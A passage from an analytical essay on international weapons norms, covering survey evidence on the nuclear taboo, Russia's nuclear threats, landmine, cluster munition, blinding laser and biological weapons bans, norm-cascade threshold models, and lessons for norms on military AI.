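*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether the American public sees nuclear use as unthinkable. If so, people's views of it should not change much when its military advantages change. According to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*, the polling firm YouGov formed five groups of about 150 people. In one experiment, participants read an invented news story about terrorists in Syria who had obtained stolen Russian nuclear weapons. Some read that a nuclear and a conventional attack on the terrorists' base each had a 90 percent chance of success, while others read that the nuclear attack was more likely to succeed.

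The researchers found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and people's answers depended largely on what the weapons would achieve. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that this is a problem for Tannenwald's account because a belief that something is wrong should not change so easily when the costs and benefits do.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a scenario closer to the situation in 1945. Participants imagined a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion or try to end the war with an air strike on civilians. Stanford News (2017) reports that 60 percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, published in War on the Rocks, suggests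 that a desire for revenge may have contributed, since many people favoured a nuclear strike even when the war could end without one.

People in other countries seem to share this willingness. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and in all four countries many people supported nuclear strikes that offered a military advantage.

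Americans' approval of the 1945 atomic bombings fell from 85 percent just after the war to 45 percent in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. People may judge a past attack more harshly than one that would save their own country's soldiers. Experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans are consistent with this. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that even opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. People with strongly punitive attitudes were especially likely to support strikes.

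It is less clear how much these results reveal about leaders. Someone filling in a questionnaire doesn't have to give the order, answer to allies or live with the consequences. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. Researchers who questioned American military officers and strategists after Russia invaded Ukraine found them significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons gave answers closer to those of the officers and strategists. A real crisis would probably make more people think about nuclear war, though it would also make more of them afraid and angry.

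The surveys do weaken one part of Tannenwald's explanation. Eisenhower and Nixon held back partly because they expected public outrage. A president today who believed these polls might expect approval at home, at least for a while, so restraint would have to come from his own convictions, his advisers or foreign opinion. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes the research more broadly, arguing that a choice between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations hides the different ways leaders come to use nuclear weapons or refrain. Eisenhower's restraint in 1953 is a good example, because he rejected the norm but still factored it into his calculations.

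### Russia's threats since 2022

The norm has faced its most serious recent challenge in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert three days after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Russia later announced that it had stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in November 2024 it widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows their use. These moves gave reason to ask whether Putin would break the norm, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* The change in doctrine continued an older trend. Russia gave up the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993 and lowered its threshold for nuclear use again in 2000, which Tannenwald connects with the weakness of its conventional forces and the enlargement of NATO.

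Russia has suffered heavy losses in its war with Ukraine without using a nuclear weapon. Even when Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, Russia responded with conventional forces. This restraint is encouraging, but a taboo is only one possible reason for it. Putin may have feared an American military response or the loss of Chinese support, or he may have doubted that a nuclear strike would help his army. Tannenwald could study Eisenhower's motives because the United States eventually released the minutes of his meetings. Researchers have no comparable records from the Kremlin, so they can't yet use her test to distinguish these explanations.

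Other governments defended the norm. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia accepted the text but continued to make threats, so the declaration did little to strengthen the part of the norm that concerns threats.

In 2005 Tannenwald listed developments that could weaken the taboo, including challenges to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, doctrines that give nuclear weapons new roles, and governments using nuclear threats and deployments as policy tools. Russia has done the last two, and the treaty's review conferences keep failing. So far, non-use has outlasted the conditions that she thought would protect it. The surveys and Russia's conduct both suggest that the norm is weaker as a shared moral belief than as a habit. That habit is more than eighty years old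 and still matters a great deal, but it could be hard to restore if a major power broke it.

### Which features carry over to AI

A nuclear explosion in war is a single event that nobody can hide or mistake for something else, so other governments know at once that a state has broken the norm. Most uses of AI aren't like this. An army can introduce software gradually, first to sort information, then to recommend an action, and later to carry it out unless someone objects. There may be no clear moment when the army breaks a rule, and outsiders may never learn that it did.

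The visibility of violations affects the growth of a norm as well as its enforcement. Each year without a nuclear attack strengthened the taboo because everyone could see that none had occurred. If governments could secretly let machines make certain decisions, a year without any known violation would be much less reassuring, because violations might have gone undetected.

AI is also harder to classify than nuclear weapons, although the nuclear line was not always obvious. In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a larger version of the weapons they already had, and they came to treat it differently only after years of argument. Even so, campaigners could use physics to draw a clear line. Cohen's imaginary weapons counted as nuclear because they involved a nuclear explosion, even though their effects were conventional. If a commander always accepts a machine's advice, no physical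 fact separates that machine from one that decides for him. An AI norm would need a category that people can recognise without seeing the code.

Hiroshima gave the anti-nuclear movement a first case that people remembered, with victims they could name and photograph. AI has no equivalent so far. A disaster might provide one, though it would not necessarily lead to a norm. Most Americans approved of the bombing at the time, and it became a warning only after survivors, scientists and protesters changed how people understood it. After an AI disaster, people could also disagree about whether the machine, its operator or its manufacturer was to blame.

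The nuclear taboo had time to develop because nuclear weapons spread slowly. They were difficult to build, and later the Non-Proliferation Treaty discouraged other countries from trying. AI software is much easier to copy, although the most advanced AI systems still require expensive hardware. A norm that takes fifteen or twenty years to form might come too late for a technology that many actors could have within five.

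Human control over nuclear launch is the AI norm that can benefit most from this history, because it concerns one decision and people already fear nuclear war. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether governments were following it. The side effect from the Gulf War could also recur. If governments come to think that only the final decision must not be automated, they may find it easier to automate the earlier steps.

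## Do ban treaties change the behaviour of powers that refuse to join?

A comprehensive ban that the major powers reject can still do some good if it changes how they behave. The best evidence comes from the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which most countries joined but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States stayed close to the main terms of the landmine treaty for about twenty years and then moved away from them again. Russia changed its conduct much less. The nuclear ban treaty is newer and has not yet had a visible effect on any arsenal.

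### How a ban could reach states outside it

One way a ban can influence powers that refuse to join is through stigma, which also attaches to nuclear weapons. In his article *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price described how campaigners stigmatised landmines. They publicised the injuries that mines caused and tied the new rule to an old one, that soldiers must distinguish between combatants and civilians. Mines can't make that distinction because they explode under whoever steps on them. Critics had once had to show that mines did more harm than good, but the campaign shifted the burden of proof to governments that wanted to keep mines, which had to explain why they needed them.

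A ban can also affect outsiders through their allies. Members of the landmine treaty promise not to help anyone do what it forbids, so an outsider that fights alongside them has to plan around their rules. In 2002, for example, the United States removed its antipersonnel mines from storage in Norway, which had joined the treaty.

Companies may feel pressure even if their government does not join a ban treaty, because they need investors and foreign customers. Singapore never joined the landmine treaty, but its only known producer said in 2015 that it no longer made or sold antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, saying that the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

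Ban treaties also reduce the number of suppliers. The *Landmine Monitor* lists 36 treaty members that once produced antipersonnel mines, so a country without its own factories has fewer places to buy them. This does little to restrain a major power, which can make its own. A legislature can also write part of a ban into domestic law without joining the treaty, as the US Congress did when it stopped exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992.

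Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which studies the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, argues that such treaties can change what counts as acceptable conduct even for powerful states that reject them. Members and campaigners judge every state by the new standard, and states that have not joined begin to limit their conduct or make excuses for it. This influence is hard to distinguish from a loss of interest in the weapon, since an army may stop laying mines because it now fights mainly from the air. A convincing case would be a state outside the treaty whose generals wanted mines but had to do without them.

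### Landmines before and after 1997

US forces scattered about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, including some 28,000 antipersonnel mines, according to the US General Accounting Office. Since the treaty, the United States has used antipersonnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and has produced no new ones, Abramson writes. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the campaign's latest report, which cites visual evidence that American aircraft may have dropped mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The report describes them as antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover.

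Russia laid mines in Chechnya before and after the Mine Ban Treaty was signed in 1997, and has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. It also develops new types, and markings on some mines found in Ukraine show that Russia made them as recently as 2021. One of these, the POM-3, has a sensor that detects footsteps, and its designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians. The claim is doubtful, but campaigners object to mines mainly because they can't make this distinction, which suggests that even Russian engineers felt some need to justify their product.

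China has said and done less about antipersonnel mines. It keeps the option of producing them, but the *Landmine Monitor* does not list it among the countries that seem to be doing so.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of antipersonnel mines since the treaty | One incident, in 2002 | Extensive, above all in Ukraine | Not among the recent users that monitors list |
| Production | None since the treaty, but current policy allows it | Active, with new models | Keeps the option |
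| Exports | Moratorium since 1992, with an exception for Ukraine in 2024 | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Stockpile | 3 million | 26.5 million | "Less than" 5 million |

The record is most impressive on exports. Between 1999 and late 2024, the campaign's researchers never conclusively documented a transfer of antipersonnel mines from one state to another. They credit the campaign and the stigma the treaty created, but the timing supports only part of this explanation. The American export moratorium dates from October 1992, the same month in which six organisations founded the campaign, and Russia and China announced theirs in 1994 and 1996. All three came before the treaty was drafted, so it can't have caused them, though it may have helped them last.

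Estimates of stockpiles are also uncertain. The campaign estimated in 1999 that countries outside the treaty had about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and it now thinks they may have fewer than 50 million. However, it once estimated China's stockpile at 110 million, and China told it in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. If the 1999 total included the old estimate for China, this correction accounts for nearly the whole decline. China may have destroyed most of its mines, or it may never have had so many. Russia, the United States and others have destroyed some of theirs, partly because the mines were obsolete.

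These numbers allow a rough check on the worked example, in which a ban had to move outsiders about 4 percent of the way towards giving up a technology. The five largest stockpiles outside the treaty contain about 45 million mines, of which Russia has 59 percent and the United States less than 7 percent. If the treaty had restrained the United States completely and nobody else, it would have moved this group just under 7 percent of the way towards giving up mines. That exceeds the threshold, but the result depends entirely on the United States continuing to hold back.

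### Reversals in American policy

American policy on mines has changed direction with each president since 2014. That year Barack Obama announced that the United States would no longer produce, acquire or replace antipersonnel mines, or use them outside the Korean Peninsula, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's disturbing legacy on landmines*. Donald Trump's first administration cancelled this policy in January 2020. In June 2022 the Biden administration again aligned American policy outside Korea with the Mine Ban Treaty's key provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*.

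When the Department of Defense announced the 2020 change, it complained that the earlier restrictions had created "a critical capability gap". This is evidence for Bower's argument, because it suggests that American commanders had wanted these mines while a president denied them the mines for several years, on terms taken largely from a treaty the country had never joined. Military convenience does not explain that well. But the restraint did not last, since two presidents adopted such a policy and a Trump administration later cancelled it each time.

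In November 2024, before his successor took office, Biden approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine, making an exception to his own ban on transfers. Mutalov (2024), in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, reports the administration's reason that Ukraine needed to slow Russian advances. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern. The United States announced a second delivery two weeks later.

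Trump's second administration went further. In a memo of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025) reported that the president had rescinded Biden's policy. Regional commanders may now authorise the use of mines anywhere when a mission in a major conflict requires them. The military may develop and buy new mines, and it will destroy old ones only if they no longer work or are unsafe. The department gave officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy.

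Despite all these changes, both Trump administrations kept a commitment not to use "persistent" mines, those that neither destroy nor deactivate themselves. The 2025 memo requires every activated mine to be built to destroy itself within 30 days and to have a backup that disables it. Biden's defence secretary said the mines sent to Ukraine were also temporary. The policy goes beyond the amended mines protocol of 1996, a narrower agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that the United States did join and that both Trump administrations promised to obey.

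This part of the record supports narrow norms, although the American military gives up little by following the rule against persistent mines, since its temporary mines do much the same job in battle. The rule has also changed how Washington defines the problem. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines that target people, however long they last. The Pentagon said in 2020 that it no longer needed to distinguish antipersonnel mines from antivehicle mines, because all the mines in its operational inventory had safety features. An administration that thinks this way can return to using antipersonnel mines and still claim to be acting responsibly.

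### Ukraine and the European withdrawals

The war in Ukraine has also weakened the landmine ban among its own members. Ukraine joined the treaty but missed the June 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, which still contained almost 3.4 million mines in 2025. On 18 July that year, it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war. The treaty doesn't allow this, and it doesn't let a country at war withdraw. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since used and produced antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones.

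Three months before the announcement, Ukraine's official report to the other members had denied, in capital letters, that the country produced antipersonnel mines. Social media posts suggested otherwise. One group of volunteers was collecting parts for 10,000 mines and boasted that they had no self-destruct mechanism. The denial suggests that Ukraine still thought production would damage its reputation, but this concern did not stop production.

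Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025 that they were withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, but so does Norway, which has stayed in, so a shared border alone does not explain the withdrawals. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, equal to more than a quarter of the 55 million that treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s. Polish officials have talked about exporting some to allies. Finland plans to make one million, starting in 2028.

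In these cases a non-member changed the members' behaviour. Russia's refusal to give up mines and its invasion of Ukraine gave its neighbours a reason to take them back. The remaining members did little to penalise those that left. At their annual meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Stigma depends on states being willing to condemn violations, and many were reluctant to condemn countries that feared a Russian attack.

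Most members have stayed in the treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties, of which 157 report having no stockpile. Lebanon joined during a conflict. Casualties worldwide rose to at least 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020, but this figure is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it includes people killed or injured by explosives left from earlier wars. Syria's figure rose by more than half as refugees returned to contaminated land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

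### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode and later injure people, as mines do. Members of the 2008 convention have kept their promises well. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any country after it joined, and 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million of these weapons. The convention has 112 parties, fewer than the landmine treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave, and 47 countries condemned its decision, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025).

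There are signs that the convention initially influenced the United States. American forces used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003, but since the convention's adoption in May 2008, the only well-documented American use is one strike in Yemen in December 2009. Within weeks of the adoption, the Pentagon also announced a narrower rule of its own, under which, after 2018, it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It gave up this rule in November 2017, with the deadline approaching and no adequate replacement ready.

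American policy has since moved further from the convention. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract with an Israeli manufacturer for new ones, although Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) adds that the United States seems to be planning to produce them itself again, and that the State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that researchers have also received allegations that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran in 2026, but could not verify them.

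Russia used cluster munitions in Georgia three months after the Convention on Cluster Munitions was adopted, and has used them throughout the war in Ukraine. Most recently, these have included some made in North Korea. China is among nine countries where researchers found evidence of new production in 2025 and 2026. The United States reported a stockpile of more than 6 million cluster munitions in 2011. Russia and China have published no comparable figure.

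A working paper for the 2026 review conference, published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), says the treaty has strengthened the global norm against these weapons, but that accessions have slowed and use and production continue. The norm is strong among members, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. But the United States, the non-member that had moved furthest towards the convention, began exporting the weapons again when a partner needed them in a large war.

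### What the nuclear ban treaty has changed

MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reports that the nuclear ban treaty had 73 parties by March 2025. It had 75 by December 2026, so it has recently gained about one member a year.

America's allies have moved further away from the nuclear ban treaty. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of its members, in 2022 and 2023. No NATO country sent observers to the 2026 review conference, and neither did Japan, according to Jiji Press's *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. By early 2025, European governments were discussing whether to accept French nuclear protection or develop nuclear weapons of their own. The treaty did not prevent this shift, though the war in Ukraine and doubts about American support explain it better than anything in the treaty does.

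The treaty's supporters also hope to cut off funding for companies that make nuclear weapons. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) counted 306 financial institutions with investments in 24 major nuclear weapons companies in a report from late 2022, and 287 in one from early 2024. It is hard to know whether the treaty caused this decline, since Norway's state pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, was already excluding such companies more than a decade before the treaty. Governments pay for these weapons, so a manufacturer that loses some shareholders still has its orders.

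The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 14,900 warheads at the start of 2017 to 12,241 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports the later figure. The fall came mainly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, so it is not good evidence that the ban treaty changed their behaviour. Over the same period China's arsenal roughly doubled, and the world total is now expected to grow. Russia has widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power has attributed a reduction to the treaty.

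Besides the members and signatories, 46 countries attended the treaty's first review conference as observers. The conference closed with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. The members agreed on a UN-managed programme that will match people harmed by nuclear tests with governments and organisations willing to help them. They postponed a trust fund for victims and set up a committee to prepare it. They will meet again in November 2028.

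Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. WPXI reports that Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and that France had just widened its law on compensation for test victims. The meeting had only just begun or was about to begin, so it can't have contributed much to either decision. Years of campaigning connected with the treaty may have contributed, since help for victims is one of the treaty's main themes. If so, the treaty has changed how two nuclear powers deal with the effects of past tests, but not their plans for their weapons.

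### Public support without a change of policy

Stigma can work in a democracy only if voters care. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested this with a survey experiment in the United States, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022). About two-thirds of the respondents who read no arguments supported joining the treaty. Others, selected at random, first read criticisms like those American officials make or learned that other people opposed the treaty, and these messages could reduce support.

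The same researchers surveyed 1,333 people in Japan for an article published in 2020. Among those shown no arguments against the treaty, about 75 percent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 percent were opposed and 7.3 percent were undecided. Here too, some respondents read policy arguments against joining or encountered social pressure, but neither produced a majority against the treaty.

Japan's government would not even observe the review conference, although Japan should be a favourable case for the ban's supporters. It is a democracy, its people remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a large majority agrees with the treaty. The government did include a neutral mention of the treaty in the disarmament resolution it sponsored in October 2026, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). People can support a treaty in a survey without basing their vote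 on it, and Japanese governments have evidently judged American protection more important than the majority's view. The surveys also can't show that the treaty created the support, since many people in both countries disliked nuclear weapons long before 2017.

### Telling slow success from failure

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty reply that stigma takes decades to develop. The nuclear taboo took fifteen or twenty years to seriously constrain American presidents, and the treaty has been in force for less than six. This is a fair point, but a supporter could say the same after any number of years without results, so the claim is only useful if it leads to predictions.

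The history of landmines gives limited support to the idea that stigma grows with time. Exports stopped before the treaty existed, and the United States came closest to the treaty's terms between 2014 and 2024. Since then the pressure on outsiders seems to have weakened. Outsiders would also have to give up much more to comply with a nuclear ban. Obama could give up most uses of antipersonnel mines because the US army had alternatives, whereas nuclear powers regard their arsenals as the basis of their security.

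Some observations would nevertheless separate the two possibilities:

| What to observe | Sign of slow success | Sign of failure | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allies | One joins, or sends home the American nuclear weapons it hosts | They avoid the treaty's meetings | No NATO country or Japan attended as an observer |
| Industry | Companies refuse nuclear contracts and give the treaty as a reason | Other investors replace those who leave | Fewer institutions invest, but production continues |
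| Doctrine | A nuclear power gives its weapons a smaller role after a debate about the treaty | The role of nuclear weapons grows | Russia has widened its doctrine |
| Internal records | Officials complain in private that the treaty limits them | Officials ignore it | Still secret |

The allies are the most informative of these cases, because they have something to lose and could act without waiting for the United States or Russia to disarm. If a NATO member joined the ban and the alliance adjusted its plans, that would be strong evidence for the supporters' view. If no ally has moved by the mid-2030s, even after a period of lower tension with Russia, the argument that stigma needs more time will be much harder to defend. Internal government records would be the best evidence, as they were for Eisenhower's frustration with the nuclear taboo, but researchers may have to wait decades for them.

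### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

Major powers often ignore bans they have not joined, but their membership does not guarantee that a ban will work. The United States, Russia and China belong to two other bans, one of which has worked well while the other failed badly for almost twenty years.

By the early 1990s armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance. On 13 October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol that forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. This narrow definition still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and the protocol does not apply if such a laser blinds someone by accident. The protocol also does not ban research or production, so it is closer to a narrow use norm than to a comprehensive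 ban.

Some states did give something up. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the same month, shortly after adopting its own policy against weapons of this kind. China had been offering a portable blinding laser for sale that year and joined the protocol in 1998, followed by Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009. Since then, there have been no confirmed reports of an army using such a weapon in battle. The restraint was fairly easy because no army yet depended on these lasers and each could imagine its own soldiers being blinded. The campaigners' timing was therefore important, as they asked for the rule while the weapons were still prototypes.

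The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapon. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sponsored it. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and he saw little military use for biological ones. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

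The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

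Governments later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Inspection is difficult because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. The US State Department still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

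The motive to cheat and the chance of getting away with it explain the difference between these two cases better than membership does. Blinding lasers gave armies little that they could not get in other ways. Soviet leaders seem to have believed that the United States was also cheating on the biological weapons ban, and they knew that nobody could inspect their laboratories. Soviet membership made matters worse in one respect, because many governments believed that the country had given up biological weapons. Other governments could see that Russia had never renounced landmines, and could plan accordingly.

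## Can a cheap commitment grow into a lasting norm?

The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and secretly kept making them, so signing a ban doesn't guarantee compliance. Supporters of narrow norms still hope that a promise that requires little today, such as the American and Chinese statement on nuclear launch, will become harder to break as other states repeat it and officials get used to it. The norm against chemical weapons did grow stronger, but governments took 68 years to get from banning their use to banning their possession. A US–China promise about commercial hacking, however, was in dispute within three years.

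### From a few supporters to a habit

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. In the second, the norm cascade, states adopt it quickly because others have. Governments want to look respectable, and those that already follow the norm praise the states that join and criticise the rest. In the last stage, internalisation, which many norms never reach, states follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone debates it.

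A norm can spread slowly for decades and then suddenly speed up, as women's suffrage did. American campaigners demanded the vote at a convention in Seneca Falls in 1848, but only twenty countries had granted it by 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, including countries where nobody had campaigned hard for it.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, a rule of thumb they drew from past cases without a theory to explain it. In May 1997, 60 states, about a third, supported a ban on landmines, and about twice as many signed the treaty that December. The early adopters must also include some critical states, those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. Britain and France, which both produced landmines, came out in favour of the treaty in mid-1997. A norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the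 United States.

The nuclear ban treaty meets the first condition, since its 75 members are 38 percent of the world's states, but not the second, since none of them is a nuclear power. No cascade has followed. Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, argues that a norm can also take off because great powers oppose it, if campaigners and leading states organise the cascade themselves. That may explain why so many countries joined those two treaties. But the cascade among other states did not stop American policy on both weapons from later moving away from the treaties.

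### Ten states and one gap

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window.

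The same reasoning applies to ten states deciding whether to adopt a norm. The two groups below are identical except that state E waits for four members in the first group and five in the second.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Final members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

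In the first group, A joins on its own, B follows A, and each new member brings in the next until all ten have joined. In the second group, A to D join and then nobody moves, because E and F are both waiting for a fifth member. If r(t) is the share of states that have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops where F(r) = r. In the second group that happens at r = 0.4, because only four of the ten states have a threshold of four or less.

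The average threshold is nearly the same in both groups, 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second. An observer who saw the second norm stall might conclude that six states rejected it, although five of them have the same preferences as in the first group. The second norm also stalls after passing the one-third mark, so reaching a third of states doesn't guarantee a cascade. A diplomat who persuaded either E or F to join one step earlier would bring in everyone.

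Real governments often wait for a particular rival to join, no matter how many others have. Suppose J, the strongest military power, will join only after the other nine states have, and E won't join before J does. The norm again stops at four members. But if E and J joined together, membership would rise to six and the other four states would follow. This is a reason to start with a deal between the main rivals, even a modest one.

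States can also abandon a norm together, which Granovetter's simple model doesn't allow for. The five European states that withdrew from the landmine treaty did so at around the same time, and support for declarations on military AI has fallen too.

### How an empty promise can bind

A government that makes a promise for show gives its critics a text to quote. It can ignore them for a while, but eventually it has to argue that the promise doesn't apply, has lapsed or was a mistake. Its own officials may also take the promise seriously, write it into military doctrine, train people to follow it and buy equipment that fits it. A later government that wants to break the promise then has to rewrite the doctrine and explain why, as the Pentagon did when it loosened its landmine policy in 2020.

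Human rights treaties are a good test of this, because governments give up little by ratifying them and hardly anyone enforces them. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After allowing for other influences, such as war and economic development, she found no treaty whose members reliably behaved better than expected, and several whose members seemed to behave worse. Full democracies, however, tended to have better records after ratifying. In *Two Cheers for International Law*, she writes that members of the convention against torture are, on average, almost indistinguishable from non-members in their use of torture.

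Hathaway's explanation is that a government also declares its position to the world when it ratifies a treaty. If other countries reward the declaration without checking the government's conduct, the government can ratify instead of changing what it does. Ratification may then "offset pressure for costly changes in policies".

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found something similar in data on 153 states from 1976 to 1999. States that had ratified more treaties were more likely to repress their citizens. But states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less likely to. For an average democracy with no such memberships, their model puts the chance of widespread repression at 21 percent if it has ratified none of the six main treaties, and 33 percent if it has ratified all six. With many memberships, the figures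 are 14 and 26 percent. They describe a "paradox of empty promises": ratification can shield a government from criticism, but the treaties also make human rights more widely accepted, and activists then use those rights to put pressure on governments, including ones that never ratified.

The apparent harm from ratifying loses statistical significance once the model allows for differences between years. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also can't tell whether ratification encouraged repression or merely failed to stop governments that were already becoming more brutal. Hathaway points out that governments with bad records may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

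*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) raises a more serious problem. The organisations that monitor human rights have become stricter and now give worse ratings to the same conduct. Treaty membership grew over the same years, which could make ratification look harmful when it wasn't. After correcting for the stricter standard, the study finds that ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had looked for biased reporting in a sample of 15 countries and found no increase in coverage of torture after ratification, but that check would not reveal a standard that rose for every country at once.

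Researchers' methods also affect what they find. Hug and Wegmann (2014) note that scholars who write about norm cascades mostly use case studies and find that campaigners have considerable influence, whereas statistical studies have mixed results. *Justice Lost*, a later article by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, mentions evidence of improvement in democracies and democratizing countries. A promise that is easy to make therefore seems most useful where citizens are free to complain about it.

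Promises about weapons have one advantage over promises about human rights, because rivals have a reason to retaliate if a government breaks them. But secrecy makes weapons promises harder to check, and activists in China and Russia would risk prison for investigating a nuclear command system.

### Poison gas, from 1925 to 1993

In the Geneva Protocol of June 1925, governments promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. They remained free to develop, produce and stockpile both. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to retaliate, so they promised only not to use gas first. The United States signed in 1925 but didn't ratify until 1975.

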